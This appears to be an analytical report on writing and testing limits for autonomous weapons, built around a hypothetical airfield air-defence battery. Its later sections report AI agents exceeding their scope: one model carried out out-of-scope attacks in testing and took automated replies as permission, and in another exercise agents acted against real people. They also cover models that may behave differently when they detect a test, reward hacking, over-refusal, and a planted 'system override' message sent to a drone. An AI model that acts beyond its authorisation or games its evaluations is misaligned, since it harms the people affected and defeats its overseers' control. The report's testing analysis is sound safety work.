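The Washington ruling depended partly on the harm a refusal could cause. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable even without hostile intent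 by Anthropic. The dissenting judge thought the law required such intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery.

The same reasoning could apply to a governor that a manufacturer builds into an air-defence battery. A government may value a refusal when its own commander wrote the rule, but treat it as a security risk when a supplier did. Yet the Pentagon appears to accept some limits from suppliers. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording of those contracts may restrict the Pentagon less than Anthropic's terms did.

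By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court seems not to have ruled on the request by early December.

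## Writing limits that can be checked

Limits on a weapon, whether set by a government or a supplier, must be written so that someone reading the weapon's log can tell whether each shot complied. For example, a reader can check "Do not launch at a track within 500 metres of the corridor" if the battery records the track's estimated position, but "Take care near the corridor" is too vague to check.

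### Who settles the limits, and when

Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, points out that the Pentagon's directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without specifying what commanders must do before switching a weapon on. Deveraux proposes four "pillars". Certification requires the people who plan for or operate autonomous weapons to qualify first, through coursework and graded simulated missions. Authority determines which commander may release the weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones. Restrictions are the limits for a particular mission. Accountability covers reporting and investigating what goes wrong, perhaps with a database like the one for aviation mishaps.

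Deveraux suggests a checklist of restrictions that planners must complete: flight paths, engagement areas, how long the weapon may operate without human contact, which targets it may attack in each phase, and what justifies using it at all. Deveraux would rather forbid certain actions than permit only a short list of targets, because a short list would make the weapons less useful. Relying on prohibitions may suit a weapon sent deep into enemy territory, but it would be a mistake at the airfield. A list of prohibitions permits anything its author forgot to forbid, and an unforeseen object at the airfield is quite likely to be a friendly aircraft.

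One of Deveraux's examples shows that a limit can be easy to check and still be poor. Munitions circling over an enemy supply route might have permission to attack whenever three or more vehicles are present. Anyone can count vehicles in a recording, but this limit would also permit an attack on three buses full of refugees.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, whose main title Hepworth and colleagues later reused, is more concerned with when commanders do their thinking. In medicine, an advance care directive records which treatments a patient wants if the patient can no longer decide. Devitt proposes a similar "advance control directive" in which commanders, with expert advice and no time pressure, authorise a weapon's actions in events that will move too fast for them to follow. It would also cover events too slow for anyone to watch attentively, such as a long undersea patrol.

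To prepare one, people would change the speed of events in simulation. The airfield commander could stretch a 40-second raid over ten minutes, stop at each track, decide whether to fire, and write the reasons into the order. Devitt proposes this method but leaves the actual limits to be set for each deployment. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient consents to risks to their own body, while the commander accepts risks on behalf of a helicopter crew.

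### Can the weapon keep the limit?

A commander can write any limit, but a certainty threshold is useless if the weapon doesn't report how certain it is. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, assembled the largest list of such questions. They work at CNA, a research centre that serves the US Navy. Their team read nearly 200 documents, including some by campaigners who want a ban, and extracted 4,641 concerns. They removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy does not introduce, and anything that nobody could measure or act on. They were left with 565 "risk elements", nearly all of them yes-or-no questions, which they sorted into 13 dimensions:

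- common terminology
- continuity of legal accountability
- degree of autonomy
- necessity of autonomy
- command and control
- protected people and objects
- records from development
- records from operations
- human-machine teaming
- adequacy of testing
- training
- mission duration and geographic extent
- civil and natural rights

Several of the questions apply to the airfield. Can the commander set a minimum confidence below which the weapon may not use force? Does the weapon have an up-to-date list of restricted areas? Can it verify that a person who asks to take control is authorised? If the answer to any of these is no, the commander can still use the weapon but has to reduce the risk or knowingly accept it.

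The researchers did not rank the questions, because each one's importance depends on the mission. Going through the full list at ten seconds per question would take more than an hour and a half, so a commander needs to select from it. Stumborg and colleagues call the elements measurable and testable, but there is no agreed test for one of them, whether the system can distinguish benign from hostile intentions.

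### Putting the order into the machine

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes how orders might be given to a machine in a form it has to obey. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture is a scheme for all kinds of AI agents, from office software to drones. The scheme starts with a register that links each system to a legal person responsible for it. For a military system, that would be the defence department, and the system's file would also name the accountable officer.

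A planner writes the mission plan in the usual format for operation orders and adds clauses in code. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a rule that permits or forbids an act under a stated condition and specifies any required notice. When the responsible officer approves the plan, text and code take effect together. Before the system acts, a check called the "legal interlock" compares the proposed act with the clauses and allows it, denies it or refers it to a named commander. The clauses are loaded before launch, so the check still works if the radio fails. For some types of engagement, the plan can also require several officers' interlocks to agree.

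The worked example is a search-and-rescue drone flying through mountains under a fictional plan. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone, and two run on the headquarters system, which checks the drone's records once contact returns. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper, and they list a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation among their open questions. Nobody has yet shown that the design would work on an air-defence battery.

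The four proposals differ over how much an order can accomplish. Deveraux holds that when certified staff plan a lawful engagement, they have already exercised the human judgement that the directive requires. Stumborg and colleagues conclude that human judgement and human control are not enough to deal with the risks, even in combination. Blycha and colleagues expect to turn the commander's intent itself into clauses, whereas Hepworth and colleagues think that only simple tasks translate clearly into orders for a machine, because broader missions depend on actions that the order implies but does not state. The airfield watch is a fairly simple task, so it is a reasonable test of how far this translation can go.

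### One rule in formal logic

Deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright introduced in 1951, can express orders because it adds "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" to ordinary logic. Arkin used it to state the prohibitions and orders that the ethical governor checks. Other researchers have built command languages, such as JSwarm, which is used to guide robot swarms and borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. Hepworth and colleagues see JSwarm as an initial bridge between military phrasing and what a computer can represent.

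Suppose the airfield commander writes: "During the watch, fire at a drone within 2 km that shows hostile intent, unless the harm to civilians would be excessive." For a track *x* at time *t*, the rule permits fire only if

*start* ≤ *t* < *end* ∧ *distance*(*x*, *t*) ≤ 2,000 m ∧ *Drone*(*x*) ∧ *HostileIntent*(*x*, *t*) ∧ ¬*Excessive*(*x*, *t*)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

The time and distance limits translate well into software because the battery can measure both with its clock and radar, and an investigator can repeat the comparison from the log. The programmer can still make a mistake. If the watch runs from 22:00 to 02:00 and the software compares clock times without dates, no time is both after 22:00 and before 02:00, so the battery never fires.

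Missing information causes a more dangerous error. Suppose another clause says "not inside the corridor", and the software treats anything it cannot confirm as false. If the battery loses the track's position, the software cannot confirm that the track is inside the corridor, so it treats the track as outside and permits the shot. The safer wording requires a known position outside the corridor.

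US standing rules define "hostile intent" as the threat of imminent force, which people judge from all the circumstances they know of at the time. That judgment does not translate into a formula, where "hostile intent" is only a name until somebody supplies a test for it. The test might be that the tracked object is flying faster than 30 metres per second, has pointed at the runway for five seconds and does not answer an identification signal. An attack drone would meet this test, but so would a light aeroplane whose pilot was trying to land after an electrical failure.

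"Excessive" harm is no easier to check, because it compares civilian losses with military advantage and the two have no common unit. The commander has to weigh them, and the battery can check only whether it is following the resulting rule, such as a map of places where wreckage must not fall. It may follow that rule perfectly even after the facts behind the map have changed.

The same applies to turning intent into clauses, as Blycha and colleagues propose. The clauses given to the machine are substitutes for that intent. A battery that violates a clause has acted outside its orders, but if it follows a clause that represents the intent poorly, the fault lies in the order.

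One clear advantage of formal rules is that software can search them for contradictions before the watch. If one clause requires the battery to engage every identified drone that crosses an inner boundary and another forbids interceptions near houses, such a drone over houses triggers both. The commander can decide in advance that the prohibition prevails, as it does in Arkin's design.

### The elements of the order

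The government experts at the Geneva talks agreed in 2023 that states should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. An order for the airfield needs those limits and several more. Most of these limits are more complicated than they seem.

*Area.* A drone covers 500 metres during the interceptor's ten-second flight, so limiting where the drone can be when the interceptor launches does little to control where the wreckage falls. The order should instead limit the predicted point of interception. In some places an area limit can also replace identification. In 2018, US diplomats gave the example of a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, all of which is a military objective. An area limit cannot replace identification around a working airfield, because the airspace is full of friendly aircraft.

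*Duration.* The order has to specify whether the time limit applies to the launch or to the hit. If the authority ends at 02:00, a shot fired at 01:59:55 will hit after the deadline. The length of the watch also matters because information goes out of date. If the flight schedule is reliable only until midnight, the commander could let the order expire then and renew it with a new schedule.

"Attack drones" is too broad a description of permitted targets, because engineers will have tested the battery against particular models. If the order lists those models, the battery won't fire on a drone of any other model unless the operator selects it.

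*Required certainty.* The order can use the threshold of about 0.98 from the last section, but testers must first check how often tracks the software scores at that level turn out to be drones. Deveraux accepts less certainty when an enemy is overrunning a position and requires more where civilians may be present. That is reasonable, but the order must state who declares such an emergency. Otherwise, anyone could excuse a doubtful shot afterwards by claiming there was one.

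*Protected zones* are areas where the battery may not fire or let wreckage fall, however reliably it has identified the target. They need their own margins. The buffer beside the corridor must be at least 500 metres wide, because a drone can cover that distance while the interceptor is in the air.

*Number of shots.* A cap limits the damage from a recurring error. Suppose the battery may select only three targets before the operator renews its permission. If it begins to mislabel returning helicopters, it can fire at three at most before that renewal. A cap of three also fits the five-drone raid, in which the operator leaves three tracks to the weapon.

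*Conditions for breaking off.* Besides the directive's limits on time and area, the order needs to cover a change in the target's identification. Suppose the interceptor takes ten seconds to reach its target and can turn away until two seconds before it hits. If the battery keeps checking the track, new information in the first eight seconds after launch can still save a helicopter.

*Who may change the order.* Under the scheme of Blycha and colleagues, each step of delegation can only narrow the authority it passes on. If the airfield used this scheme, the operator could order "hold" at any moment, but only the commander could move from "tight" to "free". The battery also has to verify who sent a change, or a forged message could loosen the limits.

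*When the permission ends.* The permission should expire automatically, because a message cancelling it may not arrive. It should end with the watch, and a software update is also a good reason to end it, because the testers examined the earlier version. What the weapon should do when it loses its communications link is a separate problem, which belongs with the means of stopping it.

### The airfield order

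With these elements settled, the commander's order might look like this.

| Limit | Value | Reason | Record that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Predicted interception within 2 km of the battery | The commander has surveyed the ground only that far | Interception point calculated at launch |
| Duration | Launches from 22:00 to 02:00 local time, with dates | The flight schedule covers these hours | Time of each launch |
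| Target types | Listed models of attack drone | Engineers tested the battery on these | Label on the track at launch, with the camera image |
| Certainty | Probability of at least 0.98, with radar and camera in agreement | A wrongful shot is 50 times as bad as a miss | Probability and both sensor readings at launch |
| Corridor | No launch at a track inside it or within 500 metres of it | Crewed aircraft use it | Track's position at launch |
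| Houses and parked aircraft | No interception within 225 metres | Wreckage could travel that far | Predicted interception point, compared with the stored map |
| Number of shots | Twelve in all; the weapon selects at most three before the operator renews its permission | Limits the harm from a repeated error | Launch count and time of each renewal |
| Breaking off | Turn away if the track comes within 500 metres of the corridor, the probability falls below 0.98 or the operator orders a halt | New information may arrive in flight | Track updates, halt orders and commands to the interceptor |
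| Changes | The operator may tighten any limit; only the commander may loosen one | A forged or mistaken loosening could kill a crew | Sender, time of receipt and result of the identity check |
| Lapse | At 02:00, after the twelfth launch or after any software change | The commander's assessment no longer applies | Time and cause of the lapse, and any later launch |

In their questions about operational logs, Stumborg and colleagues ask for most of these records, including every command received, the names of the accountable people, the version of each algorithm in use and the system's position relative to excluded areas. A disposable drone may have no way to preserve such a log, as they admit, but a battery that stays in one place can.

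The log records only what the battery's own sensors and software reported. If the battery misidentifies a helicopter as a listed drone, the logged label, probability and zone checks may all look correct. An investigator might find the error in the stored camera image, and would have a better chance with a recording from another radar.

### A shot that keeps every limit

Suppose the enemy spends the first three hours sending cheap, unarmed drones of a listed model. The battery shoots down eleven, and the operator renews its permission to fire after every three shots because each shot was sound. At 01:40 a twelfth drone approaches, heading for empty grass. The sensor readings agree, the drone is clear of every protected zone, and the battery fires its last interceptor. A minute later an armed drone destroys the fuelled aircraft.

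The last shot was within every limit in the table, but it defeated the purpose of the watch, which was to keep those aircraft fit to fly. An experienced crew would probably have saved the last few interceptors once it noticed the pattern. The order did not state that interceptors were scarce or what they were for.

One repair is to add a reserve: "When four or fewer interceptors remain, the weapon may select only tracks whose predicted path passes within 100 metres of the parked aircraft, the barracks or the fuel store. The operator may select any other permitted track." The battery would then let the drone heading for the grass go by. The battery would have to record the number of interceptors left and the closest approach it predicted for each track so that the new clause could be checked.

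The repair can also be exploited. An enemy who learns of the reserve can send a drone on a path that would miss the aircraft by 300 metres, then turn it towards the aircraft in the last eight seconds. The interceptor needs ten seconds, so the battery cannot stop it. Under the original wording, the battery could have fired earlier. A margin wider than 100 metres would catch more of these late turns, but it would also let more decoys use up the reserve.

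More generally, tighter wording blocks more justified shots, because each added condition can fail when it should pass. If a justified shot has to pass nine independent checks and each wrongly fails 1 per cent of the time, the battery blocks 1 − 0.99⁹ of justified shots, or nearly 9 per cent. With twelve checks, it blocks over 11 per cent. Real checks often depend on the same sensor, so their errors would tend to coincide and the total would be lower, but it would still rise with each added condition.

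A strict clause can also be wrong in a case that nobody foresaw. The order forbids interceptions within 225 metres of parked aircraft, to keep wreckage off them. If a drone is diving at the aircraft and the battery can only intercept it 150 metres from them, the clause forbids the shot. A human gunner would take it, because falling wreckage would probably do less damage than a live warhead. The commander can add an exception for drones that are about to hit the aircraft, but the battery would then have to predict where a drone will strike, and it could get that wrong.

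The commander can have the battery refer hard cases to a person, an option in Blycha and colleagues' design, instead of adding exceptions indefinitely. The battery would ask the operator when two clauses conflict or when a clause blocks a shot that the purpose seems to require. This leaves some room for unforeseen cases, but the operator has time for only two such questions during a raid. The commander therefore has to choose which clauses the operator may set aside, and authorise that in the order. The clauses on the ammunition reserve and the zone around the parked aircraft are good candidates, because a mistake there would mostly mean lost equipment. The clauses on the corridor and the houses should stay absolute.

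## Testing whether a weapon keeps to its limits

Some clauses of the airfield order will forbid shots that the battery could make and the crew would want. Before the commander relies on those clauses, testers have to show that the battery hits attack drones and, separately, that it holds fire when a limit applies, even if firing would bring down a real drone. If a test counted only destroyed drones, a battery that ignored the corridor would probably score higher than one that respected it, despite being the worse weapon.

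### Trials in which a breach would pay

Most trials don't test a weapon's limits. A drone flying in over open grass doesn't show whether the battery obeys the corridor clause. To test that clause, the testers have to send a real attack drone, which the battery correctly identifies, towards the fuelled aircraft on a path 300 metres from the corridor. The order forbids a launch in this case, so the battery should let the drone through. The testers should agree on this beforehand, or someone will score the trial as a failure of air defence.

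Researchers build similar tests for language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task step by step. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes giving agents a strict rule, such as no air travel, and then a task, such as reaching a place urgently, that they can't complete, or can't complete efficiently, without breaking the rule. If there is no permitted way to complete the task, the right answer is a justified refusal. The paper hypothesizes that agents under pressure will mistake refusal for failure.

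*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios, nearly half of them about healthcare and clinical trials, and each comes in two versions. In one version the agent is ordered to deliver a particular result, while in the other it is told only that a lot depends on the result, so any cheating is its own idea.

The airfield testers could do the same by running two trials, adding "no drone is to reach the fuelled aircraft tonight" to the order in only one of them. If the battery breaks the corridor limit only in the trial with the added line, the two instructions conflict and the commander can state which prevails. If it breaks the limit in both trials, the fault is more likely in the weapon.

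These trials should include the operator too. The U.S. Department of Defense lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of weapon failure. At the airfield, the operator must renew the battery's permission to fire after every three shots. A trial can show whether tired operators check those shots or just press the button.

### From the simulator to the range

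Testers can repeat a 40-second raid thousands of times in a simulator without endangering anyone. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is a well-documented attempt to take a learned system from simulation to live trials. It develops software pilots for fighter aircraft.

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019–2020 contest in which eight teams' programs fought one-against-one in a simulated arena. The organisers' own opponents ranged from "Zombie", which flew straight and level, to a program trained by fighting earlier copies of itself. The winning program then beat a US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built the arena.

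The contest measured skill, and a simulator can test only the rules programmed into it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that the software consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added that rule before the live dogfights. Until then, the simulations would not have counted it as a violation if a program won by turning harder than a real airframe could stand.

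From December 2022 the programs flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to a DARPA release reprinted as I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. In the dogfights of September 2023, the X-62A flew defensively at first and later attacked, coming within 2,000 feet of a piloted F-16. DARPA says the AI broke none of the training rules that protect pilots, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

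This is encouraging evidence that a learned system can keep to rules during violent manoeuvres. But the rules covered safe flying, not whom to shoot, and there were few flights. Defense One (2024) counts 21 up to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. The flights also tested more than one system. DARPA (2023) lists four organisations that flew different algorithms, and Edwards Air Force Base says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

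In a range trial, testers also cannot fly a crewed helicopter past a loaded battery to see whether it fires. They could fly one past a battery with no interceptors and record whether the software commands a launch. For live fire, they would need an uncrewed aircraft that looks like a helicopter to the radar and camera.

### An opponent who adapts

The Department of Defense also requires confidence that its weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries", since an enemy will look for whatever the testers missed. Suppose the battery breaks the corridor limit only when two drones cross paths at the corridor's edge. In random traffic this might happen once a year, but an enemy who discovered the flaw could trigger it every night.

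The dogfight contest offers a method for finding such cases. Each new program trained against a pool of earlier programs and joined the pool once it won often enough. The software usually picked stronger opponents but varied them somewhat, so that the new program would not learn to beat just one style.

Testers could adapt this method by rewarding the simulated enemy each time the battery breaks a limit, whether or not the enemy's drones get through. Over many rounds, the simulated enemy would learn which approaches draw the battery into the corridor. A human team should also try to make the battery break its limits, since the simulated enemy can exploit only what the simulator contains.

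Such a search is good at finding breaches but doesn't measure how often they would occur on an ordinary night. Testers can measure that only in trials that nobody has steered towards failure.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the battery breaks a limit with probability *p* each time a breach would help it. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

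(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record of that length would turn up less than one time in twenty.

| Clean trials | Breach rate they still allow | Nights needed at 20 live trials a night |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 2 |
| 300 | About 1% | 15 |
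| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 150 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 |

Whether a breach rate of 1 per cent is acceptable depends on how often drones fly close enough to the corridor that the battery might breach its limits. If one does so each night, the chance of at least one breach in 100 nights is 63 per cent. With a breach rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1 per cent.

Showing the lower rate with live trials would take more than four years of nightly testing. A simulator running in real time could do 30,000 raids of 40 seconds each in two weeks, or in less time on several computers. So in practice most of the numbers have to come from simulation, and live trials are mainly for checking whether the simulator is right.

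A single breach raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one breach in 300 trials is consistent with a breach rate as high as 1.6 per cent. Repairing the cause changes the weapon, so testers who then explain the breach away and count the other 299 trials as clean are relying on tests of the earlier version.

### When the trials are the wrong ones

The formula also holds only if the trials resemble the nights on which the battery will be used. If they don't, the bound can be worthless, however large *n* is. Suppose the battery never breaks the corridor limit in clear air but does so a quarter of the time in fog, when its position estimates drift. Testers who run 300 trials in clear air will see no violations and calculate a bound of 1 per cent. But at an airfield with fog on one night in five, the true rate is 5 per cent, and another 30,000 trials in clear air would push the bound further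 below it.

The same thing happens if too few trials include situations that might lead the weapon to breach a limit. If the testers draw 300 raids at random and only three include a drone near the corridor, they have tested the corridor clause three times. Three trials without a breach allow a breach rate of up to 63 per cent.

Repeating a test can also inflate the count of trials. Software that follows fixed rules normally does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so playing ten recorded flights 30 times each produces 300 results but only ten trials, for which the bound is about 26 per cent.

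Stumborg and colleagues ask that testing represent the depth, breadth and complexity of the expected environment "to the greatest extent practicable". For the battery, the testers might list the conditions that could matter, such as fog, jamming, several drones at once and a helicopter with a dead radio, and require 300 clean trials in each. Four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, so testing every combination would take 4,800 trials. Those trials still wouldn't cover conditions the testers hadn't thought of, such as the presence of gulls.

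### After a software change

Strictly, any update resets *n* to zero, just as a repair does. Few armies could restart testing after every update, and the American directive requires less. After the initial operational tests, engineers must check that any later change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

The directive also distinguishes changes by how they affect the weapon's "operating states". At the airfield, these might include hold, tight, free and waiting for the operator's renewal. An update that adds the ammunition reserve creates a new state, in which the battery does not fire at drones heading for empty grass, and that state needs its own tests. If an update changes how the battery moves between states, for example from hold to tight, the whole system may need operational testing again.

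Militaries are under pressure to update weapons quickly, since an enemy may change its drones every few weeks. AFRL reports that teams working with the X-62A can revise an AI agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. That is safe on a test aircraft with a pilot ready to disconnect the agent. The battery at the airfield has no equivalent safeguard unless its operator can stop it in time.

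Repeating the old trials after each update takes little work and can reveal faults the update has introduced. But the trials become weaker evidence with use, because engineers who know them will tune the software to pass them. The testers should keep some cases secret and replace them once the developers have seen them.

### Language models and the rules of war

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models know and follow the rules that govern the use of force. Militaries already use these models to help choose targets, though not to run air-defence guns. The test results depend heavily on what the tester measures.

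Knowledge of the rules is the easiest thing to measure. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests language models with 519 questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and records how often they answer correctly or refuse. An operator would expect a model to pass such an exam, but a model can state a rule correctly and still break it during a task.

*WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct by testing the decisions models make in 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent for legal compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 82.2. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. Even the best score would be far too low for a weapon that fires without approval, although the scenarios were probably harder than most situations an air-defence battery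 encounters.

Refusal rates were a poor guide to how lawfully models acted when they responded. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1 per cent, yet Claude had the better compliance score. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence there was no milder than elsewhere, so a commander could not rely on models to refuse consistently across regions.

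Models do better when an order is plainly criminal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests designed to draw out violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most models refused over 90 per cent of the requests and the best refused over 98 per cent. A model that refused 98 per cent would still comply with about six. The paper warns that these refusals may not survive longer exchanges or more autonomous use.

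A model with a high refusal rate may also be useless to a soldier with a lawful question. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) presents three sets of test questions for this problem, one consisting entirely of legitimate military queries that tend to provoke refusals. Testers need both lawful and unlawful requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unlawful ones.

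Tests in which the model controls a real vehicle are rare and small. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports one in which a language model flying a small unarmed drone received a planted message claiming to be a "system override". The model refused within ten seconds and issued no flight-critical command. The team ran this test on the real drone only once. By the formula above, one trial without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

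Models under pressure follow rules less reliably, even when nobody is attacking them. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents planning journeys kept fewer of their constraints when the task grew longer or their tools became unreliable. Their compliance with explicit requirements fell more than their common sense, so an itinerary could look reasonable while ignoring what the user had asked for. If a battery built on such a model behaved the same way, its actions late in a long watch might look sensible to the operator but fall outside the written limits. Trials should therefore last as long as the watch.

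### AI agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Some evidence from 2026 comes from computer security, where developers test AI agents by letting them attack simulated networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

On 28 September it published a result about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did it. (How reassuring that zero is depends on the number of runs, since 50 clean ones would still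 allow about 6 per cent.)

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks outside them. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

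OpenAI's tests ranked the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the two organisations put the models in different situations. A buyer who saw only one set of results would have picked the wrong model for the situations tested in the other. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

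According to AISI, the main limitation of its result is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. The title of another paper, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), suggests the same problem in military settings. If a system can recognise a test, the trials no longer represent its use in service, and the 3/*n* bound fails for the same reason as it does in fog.

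In a July exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people and organisations in ten runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution. According to IT Brief UK's summary, AISI explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective.

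Anthropic disclosed four other incidents, in which Claude had information that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Under the definitions used for the battery, those attacks may have been mistakes rather than disobedience, because they were consistent with the information Claude had, which was wrong. The ten runs at AISI would need the same comparison with the system's orders and information before anyone called them disobedience.

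### What carries over to weapons

None of these percentages is an estimate for an air-defence battery. Astra is a general-purpose model that can plan over many steps, invent new routes to a goal and act on anything its software tools reach. The battery can only turn a launcher, fire it or wait. If its software follows fixed rules, it cannot invent an attack that nobody programmed, and any breaches will come from errors in the rules or in its data.

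The findings apply more directly to a weapon that uses a general-purpose model to select targets or coordinate a swarm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests three commercial models on the law of targeting in simulated conflicts, and calls it plausible that the risks it found would persist in models retrained for military use. Nobody has published a breach rate for such a weapon, so a commander who is offered one of these weapons would have to ask for trials of it under the commander's own limits.

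Some of these lessons also apply to simpler weapons. AISI's rewritten instructions did not stop every breach, so testers should check that a weapon follows its orders even when they are clearly worded. The battery at the airfield, which may refer hard cases to the operator, could also receive a vague automatic reply. It should treat only a valid "yes" from the operator as permission, and testers should check how it responds to silence, a garbled message and an automatic acknowledgement. Upgrades may also make breaches more likely, since among the successive OpenAI models in AISI's test, the more capable one broke its limits more often.

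### How a system learns to break a limit

A system can learn to break its limits because its training rewarded success more than compliance. In reinforcement learning, the method behind the best dogfighting programs, a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn the most points. It earns points for winning only at the end of a fight, so developers often add points for promising behaviour along the way. DeMay and colleagues warn that these added points tend to encourage behaviour that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game".

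Suppose the battery's developers award one point for each drone it shoots down and subtract five for each shot that breaks the corridor limit. If the simulator detects only one breach in ten, the average penalty is half a point. A forbidden shot that destroys a drone then gains half a point on average, so the battery will learn to take it. With these scores, such shots gain points on average whenever the simulator detects fewer than one breach in five. The developers can raise the penalty or improve the detection, although a very large penalty may teach the battery not to fire at all.

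A weapon can breach its limits in conditions unlike those of its training, even if the training awarded points correctly. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023) describes a "reality gap" that can make air-combat agents fail outside the simulator that trained them. Similarly, if the corridor lay to the east in every training run, the battery may have learned to hold fire towards the east instead of towards the corridor. It would pass every test with the corridor in the east, then fire into the corridor once the commander moved the corridor to the west.

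Testers can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. They can fly the same drone along the corridor's edge, sometimes towards the fuelled aircraft and sometimes towards empty grass. If the battery breaks the limit mainly when the aircraft are at risk, the reward is the likelier cause. If the drone's heading makes no difference but moving the corridor does, the training was probably too narrow.

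The obvious repair either way is to add the failed cases to the next round of training. The battery will then probably pass them, but it may have learned only those cases, so the testers need new ones to find out whether it has learned the limit.

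## Recognising a departure from orders during an engagement

A battery that has passed every trial may still break a limit in a real engagement. If it wrongly fires on a helicopter, the operator can turn the interceptor away only in the first eight seconds after launch. That is too little time to read a log, so the operator has to rely on what the screen shows and which explanations fit it.

### Signs on the screen

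| What the operator sees | Causes it fits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A launch at a track that the battery's own data places in a forbidden zone | Disobedience, including a programming error; a broken part; an intruder; a limit the battery never received | A mistake about where the track was |
| No acknowledgement of an order to hold | Jamming, a dead receiver, frozen software, or a reply lost on the way back | Almost nothing |
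| Radar and camera disagree about a track | A faulty sensor, a decoy, fog, or two objects merged into one track | That both sensors are right about a single object |
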